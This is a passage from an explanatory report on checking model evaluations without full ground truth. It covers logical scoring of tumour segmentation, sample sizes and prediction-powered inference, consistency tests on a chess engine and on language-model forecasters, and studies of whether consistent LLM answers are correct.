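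The correlations within families are uncertain. With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and among the comparisons with the test half only the 0.81 does. The last column shows how closely the two halves of the careful labels agree. For the rough-outline models on the easier task, the halves agreed at only 0.28, because the ten models' true scores on the test half lay within 2.6 points of one another. The logical score can't be expected to reproduce an order that the two halves don't agree on. For the two-target models on that task, the halves agreed at 0.93 but the logical score reached only 0.58, so it missed real differences.

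### Unscored false positives

Splitting F1 into precision and recall shows where the logical score went wrong on the easier task. These family averages are percentages, also calculated from the published tables.

| Task and measure | Logical: rough outlines | Logical: two targets | True: rough outlines | True: two targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, precision | 72.0 | 79.0 | 62.1 | 77.8 |
| Easier, recall | 87.4 | 77.2 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
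| Harder, precision | 65.3 | 85.7 | 51.0 | 76.0 |
| Harder, recall | 74.7 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

On the easier task, logical recall was almost the same as true recall, and it correctly showed that the two-target models missed more tumour. Those models also had far fewer false positives, but logical precision showed less than half of that gain. As a result, the loss in recall and the gain in precision nearly cancelled out in logical F1.

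A likely explanation is that many of the false positives lay in the undecided region, though this is an inference because the tables don't include what the models marked there. On the easier task, the true false positives fell from an average of 13,994 pixels per patch for the rough-outline models to 5,796 for the two-target models, while the logical false positives fell only from 6,583 to 3,994. The logical count was therefore 47% of the true one for the rough-outline models and 69% for the two-target models. On the harder task these figures were 52% and 55%, so the logical score left out about the same proportion for both families and the comparison between them remained valid. The percentages are rough because the two counts come from different patches.

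The training labels may explain why the rough-outline models would make this kind of mistake. On the easier task, seven in eight training patches had generous outlines, which include healthy tissue around the tumour. A network that learns to draw such outlines will also mark nearby healthy tissue as tumour. Those pixels lie inside the generous outline of a test patch, and the logical facts can only establish that pixels outside that outline are healthy.

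On the harder task, logical recall rose by 2.9 points with two targets while true recall fell by 4.2, a discrepancy that the F1 scores don't show. An evaluator with only the logical scores would have wrongly concluded that the model found more of the tumour with the new training. For a pathologist looking for cancer that survived treatment, the fall in true recall could matter more than F1. The training paper reports this fall and lists it as a problem for future work.

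The two-target models may also have had an unfair advantage in the logical test, as in the bacteria study, because they trained on the same kind of targets that supplied the facts. They still did not win on the easier task. On the harder task, the advantage could explain part of their lead in logical F1 and perhaps the misleading rise in recall, but not their lead in true F1.

### Whether difficulty explains the result

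Yang and Bu think these results confirm Yang's advice that LAF suits difficult tasks and not easy ones. But the theorems behind that advice give reason to distrust high scores, and the study's highest logical F1, 83.21, occurred on the harder task, where it correctly identified the best model.

Two tasks are also too few to isolate the effect of difficulty, because they differed in other ways. The real improvement was more than twice as large on the harder task (11.1 points against 4.9), and a large difference is easier to detect than a small one with almost any score. The harder task also had more patches with cautious outlines for the logical test (358 against 36). If the families had unequal numbers of unscored false positives on a third task, the logical score might fail there, however difficult the pathologists found the task.

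Even if difficulty is the cause, an evaluator would need to know how difficult a new task is before relying on the score. Yang and Bu had no measure of this, but *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* has since added an algorithm that estimates difficulty from the inaccurate targets. The estimates would be useful here only if they predicted which tasks have logical and true rankings that agree, and testing that would require careful labels for many tasks.

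No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* contains no experiments and leaves wider tests, including in medical imaging, to future work. The comparison that Babker requested would provide some of the missing evidence. For now, an evaluator who wants to use a logical score on a new task has to check the score on that task.

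### Drawing the sample

The evaluator should choose the cases to label at random from all the cases the model will face. If experts label only the cases they find clear, the sample will leave out much of the undecided region, and the check will miss the same errors that the logical score misses. The experts shouldn't see the models' outputs while they label, because a plausible outline could influence theirs. They also need evidence beyond the rules. If a rule treats every black speck as a bacterium and a pathologist labels specks the same way, the labels will agree with the rule even where it is wrong.

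For an average such as the share of correct answers, a simple formula gives the uncertainty. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen cases is correct, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the square root is 0.04, so the interval is 80% plus or minus about 8 points.

| Labelled cases, 80% correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
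| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula also becomes unreliable for small samples and for shares close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the model's true error rate could easily be 10%.

Patches from the same slide carry less information than patches from different slides, because they share a patient, a stain and a scanner. If each slide supplies *m* patches and the correlation between results on the same slide is *r*, then *n* patches have an effective sample size of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). For 100 patches from ten slides and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/3.7, or 27. The margin of error at 80% is then 15 points instead of 8. This is a serious concern for the tumour study, whose careful labels all came from 19 and 12 slides.

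The same models scored differently on its two labelled halves. The ten rough-outline models on the easier task had an average true F1 of 72.9 on the test half and 68.1 on the other. One possible reason is that tumour covered 40% of the test half but only 34% of the other, and F1 tends to be higher when there is more to find. This 4.8-point difference was about as large as the improvement from training on two targets. The improvement was stable, at 4.9 points on one half and 5.4 on the other, because the team tested both families on the same patches and a hard patch lowers both scores.

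An evaluator should therefore compare models on the same cases and look at where they differ. Suppose that two models both get 72 of 100 cases right and 12 wrong, only model A is right on 13, and only model B on 3. Their accuracies are 85% and 75%. If these figures came from two separate samples, the difference would be 10 points plus or minus 11, and B could be the better model. On the same 100 cases, only the 16 on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. The margin of error is

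1.96 × √(13 + 3 − (13 − 3)²/100) / 100,

or 7.6 points, so A is probably better.

Detecting a smaller difference takes many more labels. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of cases and the real difference between them is 5 points, an evaluator needs about 460 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. F1 has no formula as simple as these because it is a ratio of counts, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of slides at random from the labelled ones, allowing repeats, recompute F1, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

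Sampling the undecided region separately can also help. Suppose the rules decide 70% of cases and leave 30% undecided, and an evaluator labels 50 from each group. If the model is right on 90% of the decided cases and 60% of the undecided ones, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. The overall margin of error, about 7 points, is slightly better than with 100 ordinary random cases. The estimate for the undecided region improves more, because it uses 50 cases instead of about 30. The evaluator must weight the two groups by their real sizes, since a plain average would give 75% instead of 81%.

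### Testing the ranking

With a labelled sample, the evaluator can compute both scores for every model. It is best to use the same labelled cases for both, so that differences between the images can't cause the scores to disagree. The tumour study suggests checking the models within each family as well as all together. A family is any group of models that could make the same kind of mistake, for example because they share training labels, a network design or a penalty for breaking the rules.

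Subtracting the true score from the logical one for each model is more informative than a correlation. The logical score can rank the models even if it is far too high, provided the differences are about equal. It can't if they vary between families by more than the gap the evaluator wants to detect. On the easier tumour task, the families' average differences were 6.0 and 0.3, so they varied by 5.7, which was more than the real gap of 4.9.

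The evaluator should also split the labelled sample in half, by slide where possible, and check whether both halves rank the models the same way. If they don't, the sample is too small or the models are too similar to judge the logical score by its ranking. Labelled cases used to adjust a rule or a threshold can no longer provide an independent check, so the evaluator should keep some unused until the end.

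Passing the test doesn't justify every later use of the score. A check on ten models from two families is weak evidence that the score will work for a new family that makes different errors. If developers later select or train models on the logical score, even the old families may shift towards errors that the rules don't catch, and the evaluator will need fresh labels.

### Correcting the score with a few labels

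Suppose an evaluator has logical scores for thousands of predictions but true labels for only a few hundred. The scores are biased, and the unbiased labels are too few to give a precise estimate alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the logical score's average error on the labelled cases and uses it to correct the average score on the rest.

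For each case, let *f* be 1 if the prediction obeys the rules and 0 if it breaks one, and let *Y* be 1 if the prediction is really correct and 0 if it is wrong. With *N* unlabelled cases and *n* labelled ones, the estimate is

accuracy = (average of *f* over the *N* unlabelled cases) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* labelled cases).

The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of *f* / *N* + variance of (*Y* − *f*) / *n*).

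Suppose 82% of 10,000 unlabelled predictions obey the rules, and the evaluator labels 200 more:

| Labelled predictions | Really correct | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the rules | 150 | 20 |
| Break a rule | 6 | 24 |

In this sample, 170 predictions obey the rules but only 156 are correct, so the average of *Y* − *f* is −14/200, or −7 points. The corrected accuracy is 82% − 7% = 75%. The variance of *f* is 0.148 and that of *Y* − *f* is 0.125, which makes the margin 5.0 points. The 200 labels alone would give 78% plus or minus 5.7 points. The corrected estimate is lower because the labelled sample happened to contain a larger share of predictions that obey the rules (85%) than the unlabelled cases (82%).

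The correction works even if the rules are bad. If they accept too many wrong predictions, the average of *Y* − *f* is negative and lowers the estimate by the right amount, apart from sampling error. Bad rules only widen the margin. For example, if half of all predictions obeyed a rule unrelated to correctness, the margin would be 9.0 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the labels alone.

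A later refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic avoids this by multiplying *f* by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The best weight is

λ = covariance of *Y* and *f* / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of *f*).

In the example, λ is 0.67, and the estimate becomes 76.0% plus or minus 4.7 points. With plenty of unlabelled cases, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between obeying the rules and being correct. Here *r* is 0.59, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 300 would without the rules. The equivalent number would be more than 1,000 if *r* were 0.9, but only 208 if *r* were 0.2. So small a gain would hardly justify writing the rules for this purpose.

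Because F1 isn't an average over cases, the evaluator can correct the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then compute F1 from them. The figures below are invented pixel counts per patch for two models.

| Average per patch | Model A: TP, FP, FN | Model B: TP, FP, FN |
|---|---|---|
| Logical counts, unlabelled patches | 150, 30, 50 | 140, 20, 60 |
| True minus logical, labelled patches | +40, +45, +25 | +35, +10, +30 |
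| Corrected counts | 190, 75, 75 | 175, 30, 90 |

Model A has a higher logical F1 than model B (78.9% against 77.8%). After the correction, B scores higher (74.5% against 71.7%), because A had many more false positives in the undecided region. A bootstrap of both sets of patches would show whether B's lead is larger than the uncertainty.

This calculation needs both the logical and the true counts for the same labelled patches, and Yang and Bu didn't publish both. Pathologists could make it possible by adding rough outlines to the 400 patches that already have careful ones. The researchers could then count the false positives in the undecided region, which would directly test the explanation for the easier task.

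The method also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If the labelled cases come from one hospital and the unlabelled cases from another that uses a paler stain, the correction will be wrong by an unknown amount, and the margin of error won't reflect this. The correction also can't be more accurate than the labels.

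## Checking forecasts and chess evaluations for contradictions

For some tasks, such as judging most chess positions or forecasting events in 2028, an evaluator can't get even a small sample of correct answers. The evaluator can still ask a model several related questions and look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri and colleagues built such tests from rules about how the true answers relate to one another, then searched for inputs where a model's answers break them.

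### Chess positions with the same value

They began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates a position between 1 (a certain win for the player to move) and −1 (a certain loss), with 0 for a draw. It does this by searching ahead, and in the main tests it examined 400 nodes, or steps in that search, for each position. Fluri and colleagues used four rules:

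- Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling.
- Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White produces an equivalent position.
- When a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change the value.
- Playing the best move doesn't change the value, so Leela's rating should stay about the same after the move it recommends.

They checked the rule about rotation and mirroring on 200,000 randomly generated eight-piece boards. For each of the other rules, they used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

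| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | Below 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Swapped set-ups | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences after a recommended move don't count as failures, because a rating also reflects uncertainty, which shrinks as the game goes on. Large differences are errors under any of the rules. For about 180 of the rotated or mirrored boards, the ratings of the two equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, so at least one was wrong by more than 0.25. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which gave White a chance to checkmate, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

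Longer searches made Leela more consistent. With 3,200 nodes instead of 400, evaluation differences of more than 0.05 after a recommended move fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and differences of more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Violations don't reliably rank different engines, though. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another engine stronger than any human, giving each enough search to play evenly with Leela in a match. One version rates positions with a neural network. The other uses handwritten formulas and needed about 50 times as much search to reach the same strength. The neural version's ratings changed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of cases when the board was rotated or mirrored, compared with 0.4% for the handwritten version. When they cut the handwritten version's search to match the neural one's, its rate rose to 6.9%, so its consistency probably came from the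 extra search.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Testing random boards is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards and selects those whose ratings change most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between the selected boards, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

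When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, differences of more than 0.75 occurred on 0.01% of random boards and 0.09% of the boards from the targeted search. Two more runs of the targeted search gave 0.2% and 0.08%. But only 8.9% of the targeted search's boards had a difference of more than 0.05, compared with 15.0% of the random ones. One possible reason is that the targeted search tried only one rotation per board, while the main random test took the largest difference across seven transformations.

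The results of the team's legal tests also depended on which facts they changed. A language model that judged human rights cases rarely changed its verdict when they reworded a random fact, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they reworded the fact it gave most weight. In another test, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it switched from refusing bail to granting it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

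A model can therefore be stronger than any human and still break rules that a beginner could check. Leela's violation rate can be 20% or 0.01%, depending on the rule, the size of difference that counts as a failure, and how the evaluator chooses the positions.

### Writing questions that must agree

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of early 2023. In 10.9% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. It failed a test of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, in 58.8% of cases. These rates aren't comparable, because the team took the square root of the discrepancy in the Bayes test, so a forecast failed with a discrepancy above 0.04, compared with 0.2 in the test of opposite events.

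*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the tests to ten rules and measured all violations on the same scale. It used 242 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, plus 2,621 that language models wrote from news articles. A model with internet access checked the outcomes of the news questions, with an error rate below 5%.

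GPT-4o then combined the questions. For example, it used "Will the United States pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028?" and "Will Canada implement a nationwide AI policy before 2028?" to write a third question about whether both would happen. To avoid pairing unrelated events, the team had a model score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each rule. Another model call rejected combinations that didn't have the intended logical relation. The forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't compare its answers and make them agree.

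Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to the American law passing and a 50% chance to Canada acting if it does. To be consistent, the model must assign a 20% chance to both events happening. If it assigns 30%, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong.

The rules are strict, but the questions can contain mistakes. In one of the team's own examples, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, while the detailed criteria allow a landing until 31 December 2030. If a reworded version kept only one of these deadlines, a forecaster could correctly give the two versions different probabilities. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a forecast can change the event it predicts, so the usual rules needn't hold between forecasts that people act on. For example, a forecast of a food shortage might lead a government to prevent it.

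### The sure profit and the sampling test

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster. The forecasts are the opening prices in a market, and the trader moves them to new prices. A trader who moves an event's price from *p* to *q* earns log *q* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

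For the earlier forecaster, who gave event A a 70% chance and "not A" a 50% chance, the trader's best choice is to move the prices to 60.4% for A and 39.6% for "not A".

| Outcome | Profit on A | Profit on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | −0.147 | +0.190 | +0.043 |
| A doesn't happen | +0.277 | −0.234 | +0.043 |

For an event *P* and its opposite, with forecasts F(*P*) and F(not *P*), the guaranteed profit is

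−2 log[√(F(*P*)(1 − F(not *P*))) + √((1 − F(*P*))F(not *P*))].

Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Two forecasts that should add up to 100% produce about that much profit if they are 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but their guaranteed profit is 0.057, over five times as large. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because a few points there can turn a rare event into an almost impossible one. In the example about the AI laws, the guaranteed profit is 0.013.

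Their frequentist measure compares a contradiction with sampling error. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports the share of runs in which each event happens. Even with a perfect simulator, separate forecasts for A and not-A wouldn't add up to exactly 100%. The measure for this pair is

|F(*P*) + F(not *P*) − 1| / √(F(*P*)(1 − F(*P*)) + F(not *P*)(1 − F(not *P*)) + 0.001),

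where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A violation counts if the result exceeds 0.129, which sampling error alone would produce only 1% of the time. Forecasts of 70% and 50% score 0.29, so they fail easily. The 400 simulations are only a way to set the tolerance, and the team didn't estimate how much any real model's forecasts vary.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from eight 2024 language models, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. They compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on resolved questions. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage measure.

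| Rule | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Reworded questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least A plus B minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
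| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most A plus B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The conditional rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A is the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not-B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

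With the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten rules together were higher, at 0.85 for the forecasting sites and 0.66 for the news questions.

These correlations are uncertain because they cover at most 14 forecasters, after excluding those that did worse than always answering 50%. With 14 forecasters, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several forecasters also used the same model, so there are effectively fewer than 14 independent cases. The 0.92 for the conditional rule is the highest of many correlations and may be partly luck, but the two conditional rules also did best on the news questions.

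A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules but fails the "but" rule, because 50% plus 50% isn't 50%, and the two conditional rules, because 50% of 50% isn't 50%. These three rules correlated best with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster can't satisfy them by staying close to 50%.

The correlation could also reflect general ability, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and a better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues accept that general ability explains part of the correlation. They found that Brier scores correlated with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than MMLU scores did, but with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. The team didn't report whether consistency still predicts accuracy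 among models with similar MMLU scores. Training dates also complicate the comparison, because a strong model with older training data may forecast worse than a weaker, more recent one.

### Removing the contradictions

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions from GPT-4o-mini's forecasts would make them more accurate. For each question, their program generated a related one, obtained forecasts for both, adjusted them to the trader's prices and kept the adjusted forecast for the original question. It repeated this up to four times. The table shows the average violation on the arbitrage measure and the Brier score for the news questions after four rounds.

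| Rule used for the adjustment | Violations of that rule | Violations of all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated violations of the negation rule but made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. The average violation of the conditional rule rose from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two adjustments improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because they averaged several estimates. Adjusting for negation and paraphrase together gave the worst Brier score, 0.202. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy. Fluri and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2023, when a prompt that reduced GPT-4's negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9% raised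 its Bayes' rule failures from 58.8% to 68.6%.

This is consistent with the theorem that some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem concerns the total penalty for the whole set, and the program kept only one forecast from each set. In the trader example, the forecast for A falls from 70% to 60.4%. If A happens, that forecast is worse than before, even though the two forecasts together are better.

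Training for accuracy has had a broader effect on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions became more consistent on most of Paleka and colleagues' rules. On the arbitrage measure, violations fell by 75% for the "and" rule and 67% for the consequence rule, but increased for the negation rule. The training didn't reward consistency, so the improvement suggests that learning to forecast better can make a model more consistent. Together with the failed adjustments, this suggests that consistency is more a result of forecasting skill than a cause of it.

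### Newer measurements

Andrews (2026) accepts in *Revealed Rationality* that coherence can only supplement other tests. Paleka and colleagues checked forecasts against ten selected rules, but Andrews argues for checking a set of forecasts against every consequence of the laws of probability at once. If the set passes, no other coherence test can find a contradiction in it.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran this full check on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They built 14 related questions from four basic ranges for each of 100 cases. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the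 size of a change is the distance moved by the forecast that moves furthest.

In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Moving all three forecasts by 1.1 points would remove the contradiction, so the guaranteed profit is 1.1 cents per dollar.

Average incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though the differences in accuracy were small. Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would affect their Brier scores. The questions were also all of one kind, about one-day stock returns, which are hard to predict.

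Andrews and Sarkar also found that the wording of a prompt affected coherence. They tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less coherent, and some additions to the prompt raised incoherence about tenfold. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced incoherence almost to zero, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence between separate chats. Evaluators should therefore ask questions the way users will.

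The measured inconsistency also depends on how a model's probabilities are read. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on questions and their negations. Taking the probability from the first token of the model's answer gave an average violation of 0.293, while asking the model to state a probability gave 0.122.

### AI forecasters and professionals

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the 2024 study, and as teams they are now about as accurate as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain (P = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, however, four of the ten professionals still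 beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, came to a similar conclusion on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells their predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites a large lead for the professional forecasters at Metaculus, but Wilson's figures for spring and summer 2026 no longer support that claim.

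If professionals are no more accurate than the best bots, their forecasts can't serve as a better answer key for long-range questions. Consistency checks would be more useful for such questions if consistency still correlated with accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it may not for later models. They also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Evaluators can use these to measure the consistency of current models now, then check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate when the questions resolve.

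## Consistent wrong answers from language models

The checks on forecasts rely on the laws of probability, which hold regardless of a model's answers. An easier test is to ask a language model the same question several times, or in different words, and trust an answer that stays the same. Another is to ask several models and trust the answer they share. Neither test uses knowledge of the subject, so neither can detect an error that every answer contains.

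Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer doesn't correct a consistent error. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of 51 answers has only about a 7% chance. Repetition identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right.

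### Four combinations of consistency and correctness

A consistency check flags inconsistent answers, including correct ones, and misses every answer that is consistent but wrong.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted all four cases. Despite the title, they tested how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions, not how models judge other models. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculating a number from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and made three variants of each kind. They then compared each model's answers to the original and the variants, scored agreement from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

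| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were consistent, compared with 90% of all answers. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the wrong answers would have been consistent too. Inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones. Discarding them would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would also remove 1,577 correct answers and leave most of the errors in place.

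Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of answers that were consistent but wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. The drop is small largely because of how they calculate agreement. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs from the rest, agreement falls to 0.59, so any threshold above 0.59 already requires all four to match.

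The same arithmetic affects another result, that 78% of the consistent wrong answers were identical in every version. Those 942 answers exactly match the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 match the number from FinQA. The 78% therefore seems to reflect the format of the questions, not how persistent the errors were. The differences between the sets are more informative, with 48% of wrong answers consistent on the easiest exam and 83% on FinQA.

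### How well consistency predicts correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and correlated it with whether that answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini appears more than once because different participants compared it with different alternatives.

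| Model | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME | GPQA questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.21 | 0.47 | 50% | 50% |
| Mini (compared with nano) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 67% | 43% |
| Mini (compared with step-by-step reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.55 | 59% | 39% |
| Mini, reasoning step by step | 0.38 | 0.58 | 59% | 28% |
| Mini (compared with full GPT-4.1) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 62% | 36% |
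| Full GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 77% | 48% |

All twelve correlations are positive, but none reaches 0.6. The full GPT-4.1, nominally the strongest model, had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. On GPQA it was the most consistent model but no more accurate than mini (48% against 52%). Agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it is near its maximum on most questions.

Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the models still chose D only about 15% of the time, though D was correct 25% of the time. Someone who asks the same question 50 times with the options in the same order will mistake this preference for confidence.

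GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the limit of 0.6 doesn't hold for every model. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, the correlation on GPQA was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, which was again more consistent but not more accurate. Stopping once the answers agreed also reduced the number of answers needed by 60% without increasing errors.

In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the link between consistency and correctness on eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. Correct outputs tended to resemble a model's other outputs more than wrong ones did.

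In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models as agents, meaning that they used tools over several steps. Each model answered 200 questions ten times by searching for and reading documents. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used in its ten attempts at each question. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. On the 36 hardest questions, however, three of the four models seemed to be more accurate when they were less consistent. The table gives the accuracy of consistent runs minus that of inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

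| Model | All questions | Hard questions, original marking | Hard questions, marked by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | −4.2 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | −5.6 | +8.9 |

The reversal came from the original marking program, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. The program rejected "Pasek and Paul", for example, because the reference had an ampersand. When Mehta instead counted the words each answer shared with the reference, consistent runs did better for all four models. Each group had only 9 to 24 hard questions, so none of these gaps is certain. Consistent answers to hard questions were still often wrong. The original marking rejected 52 of 61, and about 70% of those 52 were actually wrong.

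The strongest reversal in the literature of the link between consistency and accuracy appears when comparing models rather than questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in their original wording and in five paraphrases. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51, so more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Among larger models, the correlation was 0.79.

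Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they hardly understand the question. Their accuracy figures are evidence of a more specific cause. Six of the small models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, as would happen if all six chose the same option number every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time, and six of them could account for much of the negative correlation.

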